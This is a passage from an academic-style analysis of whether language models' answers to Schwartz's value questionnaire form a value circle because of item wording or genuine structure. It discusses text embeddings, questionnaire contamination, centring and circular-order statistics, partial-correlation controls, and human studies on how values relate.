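This gives a range from 0.37 to 0.96. The strong claim would be nearly right at 0.96, but at 0.37 the text would explain about 14 percent of the variance in the model's correlations. Finding where the value falls in this range would require only the item embeddings and a set of model answers to the same 57 items.

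For now, these results can be roughly compared with those of Rozen and colleagues. If the map's two dimensions have about equal spread, congruences of 0.88 and 0.82 correspond to a misfit of about 0.28 on their scale. The text alone therefore matches the human circle better than answers to the basic prompt do (misfit of 0.42 to 0.92), but somewhat worse than anchored answers do (0.10 to 0.23). The two teams may have drawn their human maps differently, so small differences mean little.

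The anchored models' advantage over Linq-Embed-Mistral may come only from a chat model's better representation of what the items mean. The same conversion gives KaLM a misfit of about 0.65, so the difference in misfit between two embedding models is larger than the difference between the best of them and the anchored answers.

### Two readings of the embedding result

The embedding result could mean that the circle is an artefact of how Schwartz's team phrased the items. Items for neighbouring values share words and topics, so any method that compares texts will put them close together.

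The other reading is that embedding models have learned something about human motivation from their training text. An embedding depends on how people use words across a huge number of documents. People who write about career success often also write about rank and influence, partly because many people who want success also want power. An embedding model that learns this association will place an item about being successful near an item about having others obey.

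Ordinary writing does seem to contain such associations. *Development and Validation of the Personal Values Dictionary* describes a list of words for each of Schwartz's values and counts of those words in Facebook updates, blog posts, essays and book chapters by more than 180,000 people. The correlations between the counts were consistent with the value circle. Shared topics could explain some of this, since anyone who writes about church is likely to mention both custom and obedience. But questionnaire wording can't explain it, because these texts weren't answers to a questionnaire.

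Pellert and colleagues lean towards the second reading, suggesting that embeddings and human ratings draw on a shared semantic space. They attribute the unexplained 45 percent of the variance to real differences between the two kinds of data, noise in human answers or biases in the training text. Sampling error probably explains little of this, since the human correlations are based on more than 50,000 people.

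So the circle's presence in embeddings doesn't show that word overlap produced it. If the second reading is right, a model whose answers follow the embeddings is using real information about which goals go together in people's lives. The model still need not have those goals, just as a biographer who isn't ambitious can know that ambitious people tend to seek power.

### The questionnaire in the training data

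Embedding models may also have seen the questionnaire itself in training. The PVQ-RR is freely available online, and so are papers that list its items by value. Pellert and colleagues acknowledge this but don't consider it crucial, because they gave the models no hint that they were looking for a structure of values, and because their best model is of moderate size and performs well on many unrelated tasks. Neither reason is very strong. A model that had seen the items grouped by value might place them together without any hint, and it could perform well on other tasks and still have memorised a widely copied text.

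Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, looked for signs of memorisation in 21 chat models. They used four questionnaires, including the 40-item PVQ, and found mixed evidence:

- **Writing out an item from the questionnaire's name and the item's number.** The average cosine between the model's version and the real item was 0.31. A short definition of the trait or value scores 0.32, so the typical model reproduced no more than the gist. GPT-5 reached 0.56.
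- **Filling in an item's missing keyword.** The models succeeded 39 percent of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79 percent of the time.
- **Matching an item to what it measures.** The average score was 0.94, where 1 is perfect.

Han and colleagues conclude that the PVQ-40 and a Big Five personality questionnaire show strong contamination. The matching score is weak evidence for this, because a model can link an item about obeying rules to conformity just by reading it. The keyword scores are also ambiguous. Even a model at the tenth percentile filled in 41 percent of the PVQ-40 keywords, so either nearly every model has memorised a good part of the questionnaire or many of the words are easy to guess. GPT-5's ability to reconstruct items from their numbers is harder to explain without memorisation.

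These results concern chat models and the older PVQ, so they don't settle whether memorisation affected the embeddings of the PVQ-RR. One could check by writing new items for the nineteen values and repeating the procedure with an embedding model trained before the new items were written. This would rule out memorisation of the items but not of Schwartz's theory, which textbooks and articles describe in detail. A chat model that recognised the questionnaire could also answer as the theory predicts. Its answers would then form a circle that came from neither similarity between the items nor conflict between its own goals.

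### Separating shared words from shared meaning

Repeating the analysis with several measures of similarity, from crude to sophisticated, would show how much of the circle comes from shared words.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Words that two items share | Synonyms, so "annoying" and "irritating" count as unrelated |
| Static word vectors, averaged over the item | Words that tend to occur in similar contexts | Word order, and most of what a "not" does to a sentence |
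| Sentence embeddings | The meaning of words in combination | Some conflicts between items on the same topic |

Word overlap is a poor measure of similarity in meaning for some item pairs from Schwartz's 2012 list. The items about protecting one's public image and protecting vulnerable people share 5 of their 13 distinct words, an overlap of 0.38. The two items about not annoying others mean nearly the same thing but share only 3 of 17 (0.18).

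The comparison would show how much the match improves with each step. If word counts alone came close to the 0.74 that Linq-Embed-Mistral achieved, the phrasing of the items could explain most of that match. If the match became good only with sentence embeddings, shared vocabulary could not be the main cause. One would also compare each measure with the correlations from a model's own answers, since the wording account is meant to explain those.

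Nobody appears to have tested how well text embeddings capture the meaning of Schwartz's items, but Fang, Nguyen and Oberski (2022) tested this for survey questions on other topics in *Evaluating the Construct Validity of Text Embeddings with Application to Survey Questions*. In one test, they changed a single word in a question about the state of health services to make it ask about medical services or religious services. Both versions share the same number of words with the original, but only the first has nearly the same meaning. Three sentence embedding models rated the version closer in meaning as more similar in 95 to 98 percent of such cases. Word counts, static vectors and BERT, an older language model, did not do so consistently.

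The advantage was smaller when Fang and colleagues predicted people's answers to questions that the prediction model hadn't seen. They used 94 questions from the European Social Survey and 2,204 British respondents. Predictions from word counts correlated with the real answers at 0.34, those from static vectors at 0.35 to 0.36, and those from BERT and the sentence embeddings at 0.37 to 0.41. Giving each word a list of random numbers worked about as well as counting words. Information about meaning improved the predictions, but most of their accuracy came from which words a question contained and from the respondents' backgrounds.

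Comparisons between models also provide indirect evidence. All five embedding models in the study by Pellert and colleagues received the same items, so word overlap can't explain why their congruence with the human map ranged from 0.26 to 0.88. In *Measuring How LLMs Internalize Human Psychological Concepts*, Hamada, Fujisawa and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they sorted the items of 43 psychological questionnaires into their intended categories by similarity. BERT sorted 48 percent correctly, an OpenAI embedding model 64 percent and GPT-4 66 percent, against 32 percent by chance.

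Koch's master's thesis, *Computational Analysis of Semantic Shifts in Terms Reflecting Political Ideologies* (2026), comes closest to testing static word vectors on Schwartz's values. Koch trained the vectors on speeches in the German parliament and compared the four higher-order values. In a circle, the two opposed pairs should be the least similar of the six pairs. Self-transcendence and self-enhancement were the least similar, with a cosine of 0.38, but openness to change and conservation were the second most similar, at 0.51. Koch also represented the values by sentences and by contrasts between opposing words, but neither method recovered both oppositions. Static vectors trained on more general text might do better, because parliamentary speeches are a narrow source and words such as "Hedonismus" probably occur rarely in them.

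## What the statistics can separate

Item text and model answers can both produce a map that resembles Schwartz's circle, but part of the resemblance may come from the analysis. Centring creates negative correlations in any data, and a map can look round even when the values are in the wrong order. Testing whether wording explains the circle requires comparing the item text directly with the models' answers, and the usual method can correct too much or too little for wording.

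### How centring creates opposites

After centring, each respondent's scores on the *k* values sum to zero, and a sum that never changes has no variance. The variance of a sum also equals all the separate variances plus the covariances between them. If every value has the same variance σ² and the average correlation between two values is *r̄*, then

*k*σ² + *k*(*k* − 1)σ²*r̄* = 0

*r̄* = −1/(*k* − 1)

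The average correlation is therefore −0.056 for nineteen values and −0.111 for ten, whether the ratings come from people, language models or a program that picks them at random. The same averages hold for the perfect circle that follows from the anchored score curve. A negative correlation between two centred values is thus poor evidence that they conflict. The useful information is which pairs fall above the average and which fall below it.

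Pellert and colleagues do the same thing to text when they subtract the average embedding from every item. Suppose that four values have these embeddings, with θ at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees:

(2, cos θ, sin θ)

The 2 stands for whatever all the items have in common. Two values *d* degrees apart have a cosine of (4 + cos *d*)/5, which is 0.8 for neighbours and 0.6 for opposites. Subtracting the mean of the four embeddings, (2, 0, 0), changes the cosine to 0 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. Each value's cosines with the other three are then 0, 0 and −1, which average −1/3, as the formula gives for four values.

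After centring, neighbours are still closer than opposites, but the signs of the cosines change. The same items seem to show four similar values in the raw cosines and two pairs of perfect opposites in the centred ones.

Centring can also distort the order a little when one side of the circle has more values than the other. If a fifth value joins the one at 0 degrees, the mean moves to (2, 0.2, 0). The value at 90 degrees, which was equally close to those at 0 and 180 degrees, now has cosines of −0.20 and 0.20 with them. Schwartz's nineteen values are lopsided in this way, with twelve under self-transcendence or conservation and seven under the other two headings. Adding or dropping a value therefore changes the correlations among the rest.

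### The dispute over centring human ratings

Psychologists disagree about whether to centre people's ratings. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, analysed six samples, from 69 British students to 54,673 adults in 29 European countries. Centring gave rounder maps with lower stress. In the first five samples, 76 to 100 percent of the correlations between raw value scores were positive. Respondents' mean ratings correlated at 0.978 to 0.995 with the first principal component, which accounted for 27 to 46 percent of the variance, so centring is almost the same as deleting that component.

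Researchers usually subtract each person's average rating, which is called centring, because some people agree with everything. Borg and Bardi argue that the average may also reflect something real, since a person who gives low ratings to all ten values may not be guided much by values. Centring also changes a power score from a measure of how much someone cares about power to a measure of how much they care about it relative to other values. In a meta-analysis that Borg and Bardi cite, power correlates with agreeableness at −0.57 when the ratings are centred and −0.25 when they aren't.

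Their analysis also shows that the circle doesn't depend on centring. They used unfolding, a method that places people and values on one map, with each person near the values they rate highly. Raw ratings required a third dimension, but the values still formed a circle in a plane, and a person's distance from that plane corresponded to their mean rating.

Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, simulated ratings with known true scores. When a common factor such as a response style affected all the ratings, centring them usually recovered the true scores better than leaving them uncentred, except when the values themselves were consistently and positively correlated. Rudnev concludes that either choice can cause bias and that no general advice is possible.

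Asking for relative importance directly doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Bilsky, Gollan and colleagues, in *On the relative importance of personal values*, note that rating scales don't measure relative importance directly, and they had people compare values in pairs instead. If every respondent compares every pair once, the total number of wins is fixed, so the scores again have a constant sum. Paired comparisons remove differences in how people use a rating scale, but if the values have equal variance, their average correlation is still −1/(*k* − 1).

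For language models, the mean rating may partly reflect how readily a model describes itself in human terms. Centring the ratings removes much of this effect, which helps when comparing which values a model rates highest. It also removes the information about whether the model rated any of them highly in absolute terms.

### Why roundness is weak evidence

Unfolding can produce a perfect circle from any ratings. The analyst turns ratings into distances by subtracting them from a constant. As Borg and Bardi explain, a very large constant makes all the distances nearly equal. The best map is then a ring of values around a tight cluster of people, and the stress falls to zero whatever the respondents answered.

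Ordinary MDS has a milder form of this problem. Nineteen points can't all be equally far apart on a flat map, so if the correlations are all about the same, the algorithm spreads the points over a disc or a few rings. The stress will be high in that case, so it is worth checking, but low stress means only that two dimensions are enough. Coelho and colleagues point out that data can fit a flat map well even when the values are in very different places from where Schwartz predicts.

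The order is a much harder test because Schwartz's theory allows only one of the (*k* − 1)!/2 circular orders, counting rotations and mirror images as the same. The difficulty depends heavily on *k*. The last column of the table gives the average Procrustes misfit between two maps when the names on one of them are assigned at random. This average is approximated as 1 − 3/(2(*k* − 1)), which assumes that each map is equally spread out in both dimensions.

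| Number of values | Possible circular orders | Average misfit with random names |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 181,440 | 0.83 |
| 19 | about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ | 0.92 |

If the names of the nineteen values were assigned at random, the misfit would fall below 0.80 only about one time in twenty. Rozen and colleagues found misfits of 0.92 and 0.88 for GPT-4 with the basic prompt, which are no better than chance. All their anchored maps fit far better.

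A random arrangement of the four higher-order values around Schwartz's circle has a one in three chance of being exactly right. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) fits value axes from inside several language models to this circle. For the four higher-order values, the fit (one minus the misfit) was about 0.6 to 0.7, which the paper describes as strong. Randomly assigning the names to four evenly spaced points would give an average fit of 0.5. The paper also tested shuffled names, and the real names consistently fit better. But four points can't provide much evidence, and the fit was lower for the ten values.

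### Tests of the order

The most common test shuffles the names on one map, refits it to the other, and repeats this thousands of times. The *p*-value is the share of shuffled maps that fit at least as well as the real one. Coelho and colleagues used a version called Protest on people's judgments of how similar 16 values are. The fit was 0.86, where 1 is perfect, with *p* ≤ 0.001. All the values in a higher-order group shared one target position, so the test gives little evidence about the order within a group.

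A significant fit is also not necessarily a good one, because the test only rules out an arrangement unrelated to Schwartz's. In another study by Coelho and colleagues, British participants placed 57 values on Schwartz's two dimensions. The fit was 0.73, again with *p* ≤ 0.001, but the researchers concluded that the data did not clearly support the oppositions between the higher-order values.

A randomisation test of circular order uses the correlations directly, without a map. The theory predicts that two values close together on the circle will correlate more strongly than two values farther apart. With nineteen evenly spaced values, this gives 12,996 comparisons of pairs. The analyst counts how many come out as predicted, then shuffles the names of the values and counts again. Only the ranking of the correlations matters, so adding a constant to all of them has no effect.

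The statistician Michael Browne's circular model goes further and estimates where each value lies. If *d* is the angle between values *i* and *j*, the model sets their correlation to

*r*ᵢⱼ = *z*ᵢ*z*ⱼ(β₀ + β₁ cos *d* + β₂ cos 2*d* + …)

The β weights can't be negative and must sum to 1, and *z*ᵢ measures how much value *i* has in common with the others. The four uncentred embeddings above fit this formula exactly, with β₀ = 0.8, β₁ = 0.2 and every *z* equal to 1. Because β₀ accounts for whatever all the values share, the data don't need to be centred first. Centring can even cause problems, because scores that sum to zero produce a matrix that the usual estimation method can't invert. If the angles are free, the model will fit well even with the values in the wrong order, so the analyst has to compare the estimated angles with the theory.

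Ye and colleagues compared value systems using confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether narrow values group together under broader ones. It doesn't test the order of the broader values around a circle unless the analyst adds further constraints.

New measures need a chance level too. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, trained a network to judge whether an action suits a person's values. They then checked whether its internal representations of the values had come to follow Schwartz's circle, using what they call the circular inversion score. The calculation reduces the representations to two dimensions, reads off the order of the values by angle and counts how many pairs are out of order. It does this for every rotation and keeps the lowest count, *D*:

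score = 1 − *D* / (*N*(*N* − 1)/2)

With *N* = 8 values there are 28 pairs. The trained network scored 0.75 and the untrained one 0.48, where a perfect match would score 1. Zhang and colleagues call the trained result remarkably well aligned with the theory, but they don't report what a random order would score. The average over all 5,040 ways to order eight values around a circle (counting mirror images separately) is 0.72. Choosing the best rotation raises a random order's score a great deal. On this measure, then, the trained network's order is about as close to Schwartz's as a random order is on average.

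The score has other problems. It allows rotation but not reflection, although the direction round the circle is arbitrary in this kind of analysis, so a perfect circle that comes out mirrored would score only 0.57. Swapping two neighbours on the circle puts one pair out of order if they are in the middle of the list, but six if they are the first and last values on it. With eight values, the best rotation never leaves more than 13 pairs out of order, so no order can score below 0.54. The untrained score of 0.48 therefore can't have come from the formula as printed, and perhaps the code does something slightly different.

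Another control keeps the circle but puts the values on it in random order. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, trained a classifier to detect the nineteen values in sentences and tried two ways of adding Schwartz's circle to it. The first penalised the classifier during training for choosing values far from the right one on the circle. A randomly ordered circle reduced these distant errors as much as Schwartz's did, so the benefit didn't come from his theory.

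The second method adjusted the finished predictions, favouring neighbouring values and discouraging opposite ones. Using Schwartz's order lowered a measure of incoherence from 0.563 to 0.548, while the random order barely changed it. Yeste and Rosso take this as evidence that the true order matters. However, the measure counts errors by their distance on Schwartz's circle, so it favours a method that avoids errors on the far side of that circle, which makes the comparison with the random order unfair. On ordinary accuracy, which doesn't involve the circle, the two orders were practically tied (0.294 for both).

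### Holding the item text constant

All these tests use chance as the alternative, but the wording account also predicts the right circle in the right order, because the item text already has that structure. The accounts would be easier to separate by testing whether model answers resemble human answers more than the text can explain.

This takes three tables of correlations between the nineteen values: one from the model's answers (*M*), one from people's answers (*H*) and one from the item embeddings (*E*). One computes how well each table matches the other two, and then the partial correlation between *M* and *H* with *E* held constant:

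*r*(*MH*·*E*) = (*r*(*MH*) − *r*(*ME*) *r*(*HE*)) / √((1 − *r*(*ME*)²)(1 − *r*(*HE*)²))

The numerator is the observed match between model and people minus the match expected if the text were their only link. It is zero if they share only a linear effect of the text.

Pellert and colleagues' best embeddings correlate with the human table at 0.74. Suppose a hypothetical model correlates with the human table at 0.80 and with the embeddings at 0.80. Based on the embeddings alone, its expected correlation with the human table is 0.80 × 0.74 = 0.59, and the partial correlation, which controls for the embeddings, is 0.52. A second hypothetical model correlates with the human table at 0.72 and with the embeddings at 0.95. Its expected correlation is 0.70, and its partial correlation is only 0.08. Both models look similarly human on the map, but the second has almost nothing in common with people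 beyond what the embeddings capture.

Matrix regression extends the same idea. It predicts each entry of the model's table from the matching entries of the other two:

*M*ᵢⱼ = *b*₀ + *b*₁*E*ᵢⱼ + *b*₂*H*ᵢⱼ + error

With all three tables standardised, the first model has regression weights of 0.46 on both the text and the human data, and the second has 0.92 on the text and 0.04 on the human data. Regression has the advantage that it can include other explanations, such as word overlap or how socially desirable the two values are, and can fit a curve instead of a straight line. The curve matters because the strong claim of the wording account is only that a model's correlations are *some* function of similarity, and a partial correlation removes only a linear one.

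The 171 entries in each table are not independent. If a model misreads the humility items, the 18 entries that involve humility will all be wrong together. An ordinary significance test treats these as 18 separate pieces of evidence, so it makes the result look more certain than it is.

The Mantel test deals with this by shuffling the names of the values in one table, moving whole rows and columns together. This breaks the link between the tables but keeps the internal structure of each. For a partial correlation, shuffling the model's table would also break its link with the text, which the test is supposed to hold constant. The analyst should instead remove the part of the model's table that the text predicts and shuffle what is left.

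Analysing single items gives 1,596 pairs instead of 171, but most of the extra data are repetition. In 57 of these pairs, both items measure the same value and are often close paraphrases. These pairs should be left out, or the model will get credit for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing.

### Over-correction and under-correction

The partial correlation gives a clear answer only if the embeddings measure nothing but the meaning of the items, and they may also reflect human motives. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compares people's ratings of words on 28 features of meaning with a language model's internal directions for those features. Cosines between the directions matched the correlations between the human ratings at 0.76. Holding such embeddings constant may also remove real knowledge about which goals go together.

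Embeddings can also fail in the opposite way, by missing some of the similarity in meaning between items. The correction then leaves that similarity in both the model's answers and people's answers, so the two will still match even if similarity of meaning is all they have in common.

If the model's table and the human table each correlate at 0.9 with one common source and are otherwise unrelated, they correlate with each other at 0.81. Their partial correlation, controlling for the embeddings, then depends on how well the embeddings capture that source.

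| Embeddings' correlation with the source | Match with each of the other tables | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The calculation doesn't identify the source. If it is the meaning of the items, the wording account is entirely right, the correct answer is zero in every row, and the 0.61 results from under-correction. If the source is motivational compatibility, the wording account is wrong, and the 0.00 results from over-correction, because the embeddings have learned which goals go together. The three observed correlations are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only these correlations can distinguish them.

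More data can narrow the possibilities. If we knew that the embeddings' similarity scores correlate at 0.80 with true similarity in meaning, we could divide the embeddings' correlations by 0.80, and the partial correlation in the first row would fall from 0.61 to zero. Agreement between different embedding models gives a rough estimate of this figure, though models trained on similar text may share mistakes. People's similarity ratings, like those Coelho and colleagues collected, could replace the embeddings, but the raters may also draw on what they know about motives.

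Looking at individual pairs of items would also help. If the leftover agreement comes from pairs that differ in meaning but serve compatible goals, such as success and being obeyed, the motivational account gains some support. If the agreement is spread evenly over all the pairs, a better embedding might remove it.

### The closest published tests

No published study seems to have run this test on a model's answers to a value questionnaire. The closest is *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026), which covers personality, mood, empathy and related traits. It used 272 Taiwanese students' answers to seven questionnaires with 16 subscales. The researchers gave a language model one student's answers to one questionnaire and had it fill in the other six as that student. They repeated this with each questionnaire in turn, for 14 versions of Llama 3 and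 Qwen 2.5.

Larger models reproduced the pattern of human correlations better. The largest, Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct, matched it at 0.81. Hsu and colleagues then held the similarity of the item texts constant. The match fell by an average of 0.002 when they measured similarity with each model's own word representations, and by an average of 0.008 when they used a separate sentence embedding model. The largest change for any model was 0.036.

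This is strong evidence against a wording account of those answers only if the text similarity matched the human correlations well to begin with, and the paper doesn't report how well it did. If it hardly matched them, holding it constant could hardly change anything. For a model that matches people at 0.81, holding the text similarity constant would lower the match by only 0.008 if the text matched both the model's table and the human one at 0.2, but would lower it to 0.58 if the text matched both at 0.74.

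Hsu and colleagues may have measured the text poorly. Nine of the 20 items on the loneliness scale are reverse-scored, so agreeing with them means being less lonely. They flipped the scores for such items but seem to have averaged the embeddings of all the items without adjusting for the reversal. That average may capture the topic of loneliness but not whether agreement means more or less of it, in which case the controls would correct too little for the text. They also acknowledge that the controls do not rule out broader psychological associations that the models have learned.

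The design also differs from that of the value circle studies. The models made predictions about particular people from those people's real answers, so the result concerns what models have learned about how traits go together.

Correlations between tables also don't measure the size of the effects. In the larger models, the correlations between traits were stronger than in the human data. A regression of Qwen 14B Instruct's correlations on the human ones had a slope of 1.53, where 1 would mean equal strength. A model could likewise get the order of values around the circle right and still greatly exaggerate the conflict between opposing values. Neither a partial correlation nor a Procrustes comparison that rescales the maps would reveal this exaggeration.

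*From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) uses a simpler control. Models predicted people's answers to other questionnaires from their Big Five personality scores, and the predictions reproduced the correlations between traits substantially better than semantic similarity did. The paper concludes that the models reason about psychology instead of matching similar meanings. But it compares the models with only one measure of similarity, and a weak measure would make them look better.

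*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) compares how people and a model relate personality traits to one another. The human and model tables of trait relations matched at 0.765, and at 0.708 after a control for clusters of near-synonyms, so the agreement doesn't come mainly from obvious pairs like "kind" and "warm". A similar check on the value circle could leave out neighbouring values and test whether the model still orders the more distant pairs as people do. That would remove the pairs most likely to be paraphrases, but the wording of the survey items may still distinguish moderately distant values from opposite ones.

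## What the same question has shown about people

People have motives, so they are a useful test of the wording account. If item meaning also predicts how people's answers correlate, then being able to predict those correlations can't show that a respondent has no motives. Psychologists were studying this well before language models could answer questionnaires.

### The semantic theory of survey response

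Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Survey Responses*, argue that survey items correlate largely because their meanings overlap. They call this the semantic theory of survey response, and it is essentially the wording account applied to people. For example, someone who rates "Today is Monday" as very true will rate "Tomorrow is Tuesday" the same way, and someone who agrees with "I like to work here" will probably agree with "I do not want to quit this job". The first rating can't be predicted from the text, but it partly determines the later ones.

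Their main test used a leadership questionnaire on which 1,649 employees of a financial company rated their supervisors. Two kinds of algorithm estimated how similar in meaning the two items were in each of the 990 possible pairs. One had learned from newspapers, business magazines and press releases which words occur in similar contexts. The other looked words up in a database of word meanings. Together, the estimates explained 79 percent of the variance in the correlations between items. Adding information about which scale each item belonged to raised this to 86 percent.

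The 86 percent partly reflects the employees' answers as well as the text. Scale membership is known in advance, but the regression estimated its effect from those answers. The text alone predicted a correlation of 0.42 between one management style and good outcomes, while the real average was 0.16. With scale membership included, the prediction was exactly 0.16. A regression that gives each pair of scales its own constant will always reproduce the average for that pair, whatever the items mean.

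The 79 percent also depended on leadership theory. The algorithms could hardly distinguish "It is raining" from "It is not raining", so they couldn't identify which items should correlate negatively. The researchers therefore used the theory to give a minus sign to every pair that combined an item about passive leadership with any other kind of item. This was correct for 255 of the 264 negative correlations and probably accounts for a good part of the 79 percent. Applying the same method to values would have meant taking the oppositions between values from Schwartz's theory, but those oppositions are half of what the circle is supposed to show.

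In two further workplace surveys, the text alone explained 53 and 47 percent of the variance. It explained 0.4 percent in a 60-item Big Five personality test completed by 5,332 business students. Arnulf and colleagues had expected a poor result because personality tests often draw their items from a wide range of behaviour and avoid near-synonyms. The algorithms may also have been too crude, since Hommel and Arslan's later model predicts correlations between psychological items much better. Pellert and colleagues' embeddings explain 55 percent of the variance in the correlations between values, which puts the PVQ-RR closer to the workplace surveys than to the personality test.

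If correlations come from shared meaning, as the theory holds, they should also reappear in any language into which the items translate well. In *Culture Blind Leadership Research*, Arnulf and Larsen (2020) gave the leadership questionnaire to 11 samples in English, Norwegian, German, Urdu and Chinese. The algorithms predicted the correlations in all of them, though better in some than in others. Culture could account for at most 5 percent of the variance. A well-translated questionnaire could therefore produce the value circle in many countries, which weakens the common argument that the circle must reflect something basic in human motivation because it is so widespread.

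However, overlap in meaning can't produce a correlation unless respondents differ. In an honest survey, those differences come from real attitudes, and two similar items pick up the same attitude because they share meaning. Arnulf and Larsen say that the theory predicts the relationships between items but not the level of anyone's scores.

### Judging meaning instead of importance

Coelho and colleagues tested whether people's understanding of value words forms a circle when they aren't asked what they find important. They ran seven studies with 1,086 people in the UK and Brazil. The table shows how well each result fitted Schwartz's model, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit.

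| Task | Participants | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how similar 16 values are to one another | 109 | 0.86 |
| Rate how similar Schwartz's ten broad values are, with definitions | 111 (UK), 69 (Brazil) | 0.89, 0.92 |
| Compare 57 specific values with the ten broad ones | 156 | 0.80 |
| Compare the 57 with the four higher-order values | 107 | 0.68 |
| Place the 57 on Schwartz's two dimensions | 167 (UK), 86 (Brazil) | 0.73, 0.72 |
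| Sort the 57 into piles of similar values | 129 | 0.49 |
| Arrange the 57 on a screen, with similar ones close together | 152 | 0.71 |

In three of these tasks, participants worked with Schwartz's own categories or dimensions, which gave them part of the answer. The other four tasks are better tests, and the results from three of those four still fitted fairly well.

Pile sorting, the exception, produced a map that was closer to a line than a circle, with values about other people (self-transcendence and conservation) at one end and values about oneself (self-enhancement and openness) at the other. This may be partly because some participants made only a few large piles, which hides finer distinctions. Still, the result suggests that the contrast between self and others is the easiest part of the circle to recover from meaning.

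In the last study, the participants also rated how important each value was to them. The map from these ratings matched the map from their judgments of meaning at 0.74. The correlation between Pellert and colleagues' embeddings and the human data is also 0.74, but the two statistics aren't comparable, because the first is based on positions on maps and the second on correlations. The individual arrangements of 90 of the 152 participants also fitted Schwartz's model better than chance. More educated people's arrangements tended to fit it more closely (*r* = 0.28), perhaps because they understood the words better.

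These studies show that a respondent could produce a rough value circle just by knowing what the words mean, but not that people's importance ratings come about this way. Coelho and colleagues point out that people must understand values as concepts before they can see which ones serve similar motives. The two maps should therefore resemble each other on the motivational account too.

### A correlation of −0.26 and the speed of ratings

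An earlier study seems to show a much weaker link between meaning and importance. Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio (2007), in *Basic human values: Inter-value structure in memory*, raised the wording objection about people, suggesting that respondents might consult their motives only for the first value or two and then rate the rest by how their meanings relate to those. In one experiment, 48 students rated the importance of values in pairs and then how related in meaning each pair was. Values rated as more related tended to differ less in importance, but the correlation was only −0.26.

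This is less at odds with Coelho's 0.74 than it looks. The −0.26 comes from single judgments on four-point scales, while Coelho's maps average over many people, which removes most of the noise. The usual formula for the effect of noise is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If both reliabilities were 0.3, a plausible guess for single judgments, an observed −0.26 would correspond to a true correlation of about −0.87. A footnote in the study reports that distance on Schwartz's circle correlated with the gap in importance at only 0.07, so rated similarity of meaning predicted which values a student would find similarly important better than the circle did.

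The stronger evidence against the wording objection is how quickly the students answered. If rating one value brings related values to mind, the next rating should be faster when the second value is either close to the first on the circle or opposite it. Pakizeh and colleagues found this in two experiments. In a third, students chose the more important of two values, and took longest when the values were close together. This also fits the circle, because it is harder to choose between two values that serve the same motive.

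Students responded faster to pairs of values they thought were related in meaning, but controlling for each student's ratings of relatedness shrank the effect of the circle by only about 8 percent. So the circle reflects something about how people store values in memory that their own ratings don't capture.

Calling that something a motive would go beyond the evidence. A single rating on a four-point scale is a noisy control, so it removes too little. The experiment also used only about twenty pairs of values. And someone who knows that freedom and obedience tend to clash could have linked the two in memory without caring much about either.

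### Changing one value and priming another

In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009) tried to change people's values directly. Students ranked 16 values by importance. Some then saw a made-up ranking, supposedly the average at their university, that put the four values of one higher-order group at the top. Afterwards they ranked 16 other values. The table shows how far each group of values moved in the ranking on average. Positive numbers mean a rise in importance.

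| Promoted group | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Openness | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +2.34 | −2.60 | −0.13 | +0.38 |
| Self-enhancement | −2.49 | +2.33 | +0.12 | −0.31 |
| Openness | −0.30 | −0.49 | +2.40 | −1.76 |
| Conservation | +0.21 | −0.59 | −2.17 | +2.74 |
| None (control) | −0.06 | −0.25 | +0.18 | +0.05 |

In a ranking, some values have to fall when others rise. If the other three groups had fallen equally, each would have dropped by about 0.8 places. Instead, nearly all of the drop was in the opposite group. People can't have got this pattern from the made-up ranking, because it placed the opposite group at about the same level as the two unrelated ones.

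A value anchor prompt affects a language model in much the same way, and the wording account and the motivational account again both predict the pattern. A student would have produced the same table by inferring from the ranking what sort of person to be and then ranking the new values to match.

The other four experiments used priming, in which people encounter words related to a value without being asked to adopt it. Priming is a rough human counterpart to steering a model. In one experiment, 58 students unscrambled sentences containing words for security, self-direction or clothing. They then used a leaky pen and sticky crayons, with cleaning wipes within reach. The researchers scored how soon each student used the wipes or asked for another pen, from 1 (never) to 4 (during the first task). The average was 3.21 after security words, 2.84 after clothing words and 2.30 after self-direction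 words.

In another experiment, 60 students could ask for more information about quiz questions they hadn't been able to answer. They did so for 46 percent of those questions after self-direction words, 36 percent after neutral words and 24 percent after security words. In a further experiment, achievement words made students better at word puzzles and less willing to volunteer for extra research, and benevolence words did the opposite.

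These outcomes are behaviour, so similarity between questionnaire items can't explain them. But the security words included "clean" and the self-direction words included "curiosity", and the effect on the matching behaviour may come from those single words. The informative comparison is between the opposing value and the neutral words, for example whether self-direction words make people less clean than clothing words do. In both the wipes and quiz experiments, this difference was in the predicted direction but not significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.08). Maio and colleagues count it as reliable on a one-tailed test, which allows for a difference in only one direction. Several well-known priming effects from this period have also failed to replicate in larger studies, so these results are suggestive at best.

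### Changes over time and circles within a person

People's values also change outside experiments. *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) reports four longitudinal studies, one of them with 811 high school students in and around Germany. When a value became more important to someone, compatible values tended to rise slightly and conflicting ones to fall.

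Bardi and colleagues start their explanation with ordinary conflicts between values. Suppose an employee has recently come to care more about both obedience and independence. Whenever a manager asks for something objectionable, the employee can act on only one of these values. One such request may change nothing, but after many, the employee is likely to resolve the conflict by caring less about one of them. The researchers stress that opposite values on the circle, such as "freedom" and "obedient", aren't antonyms and conflict only when a person has to act.

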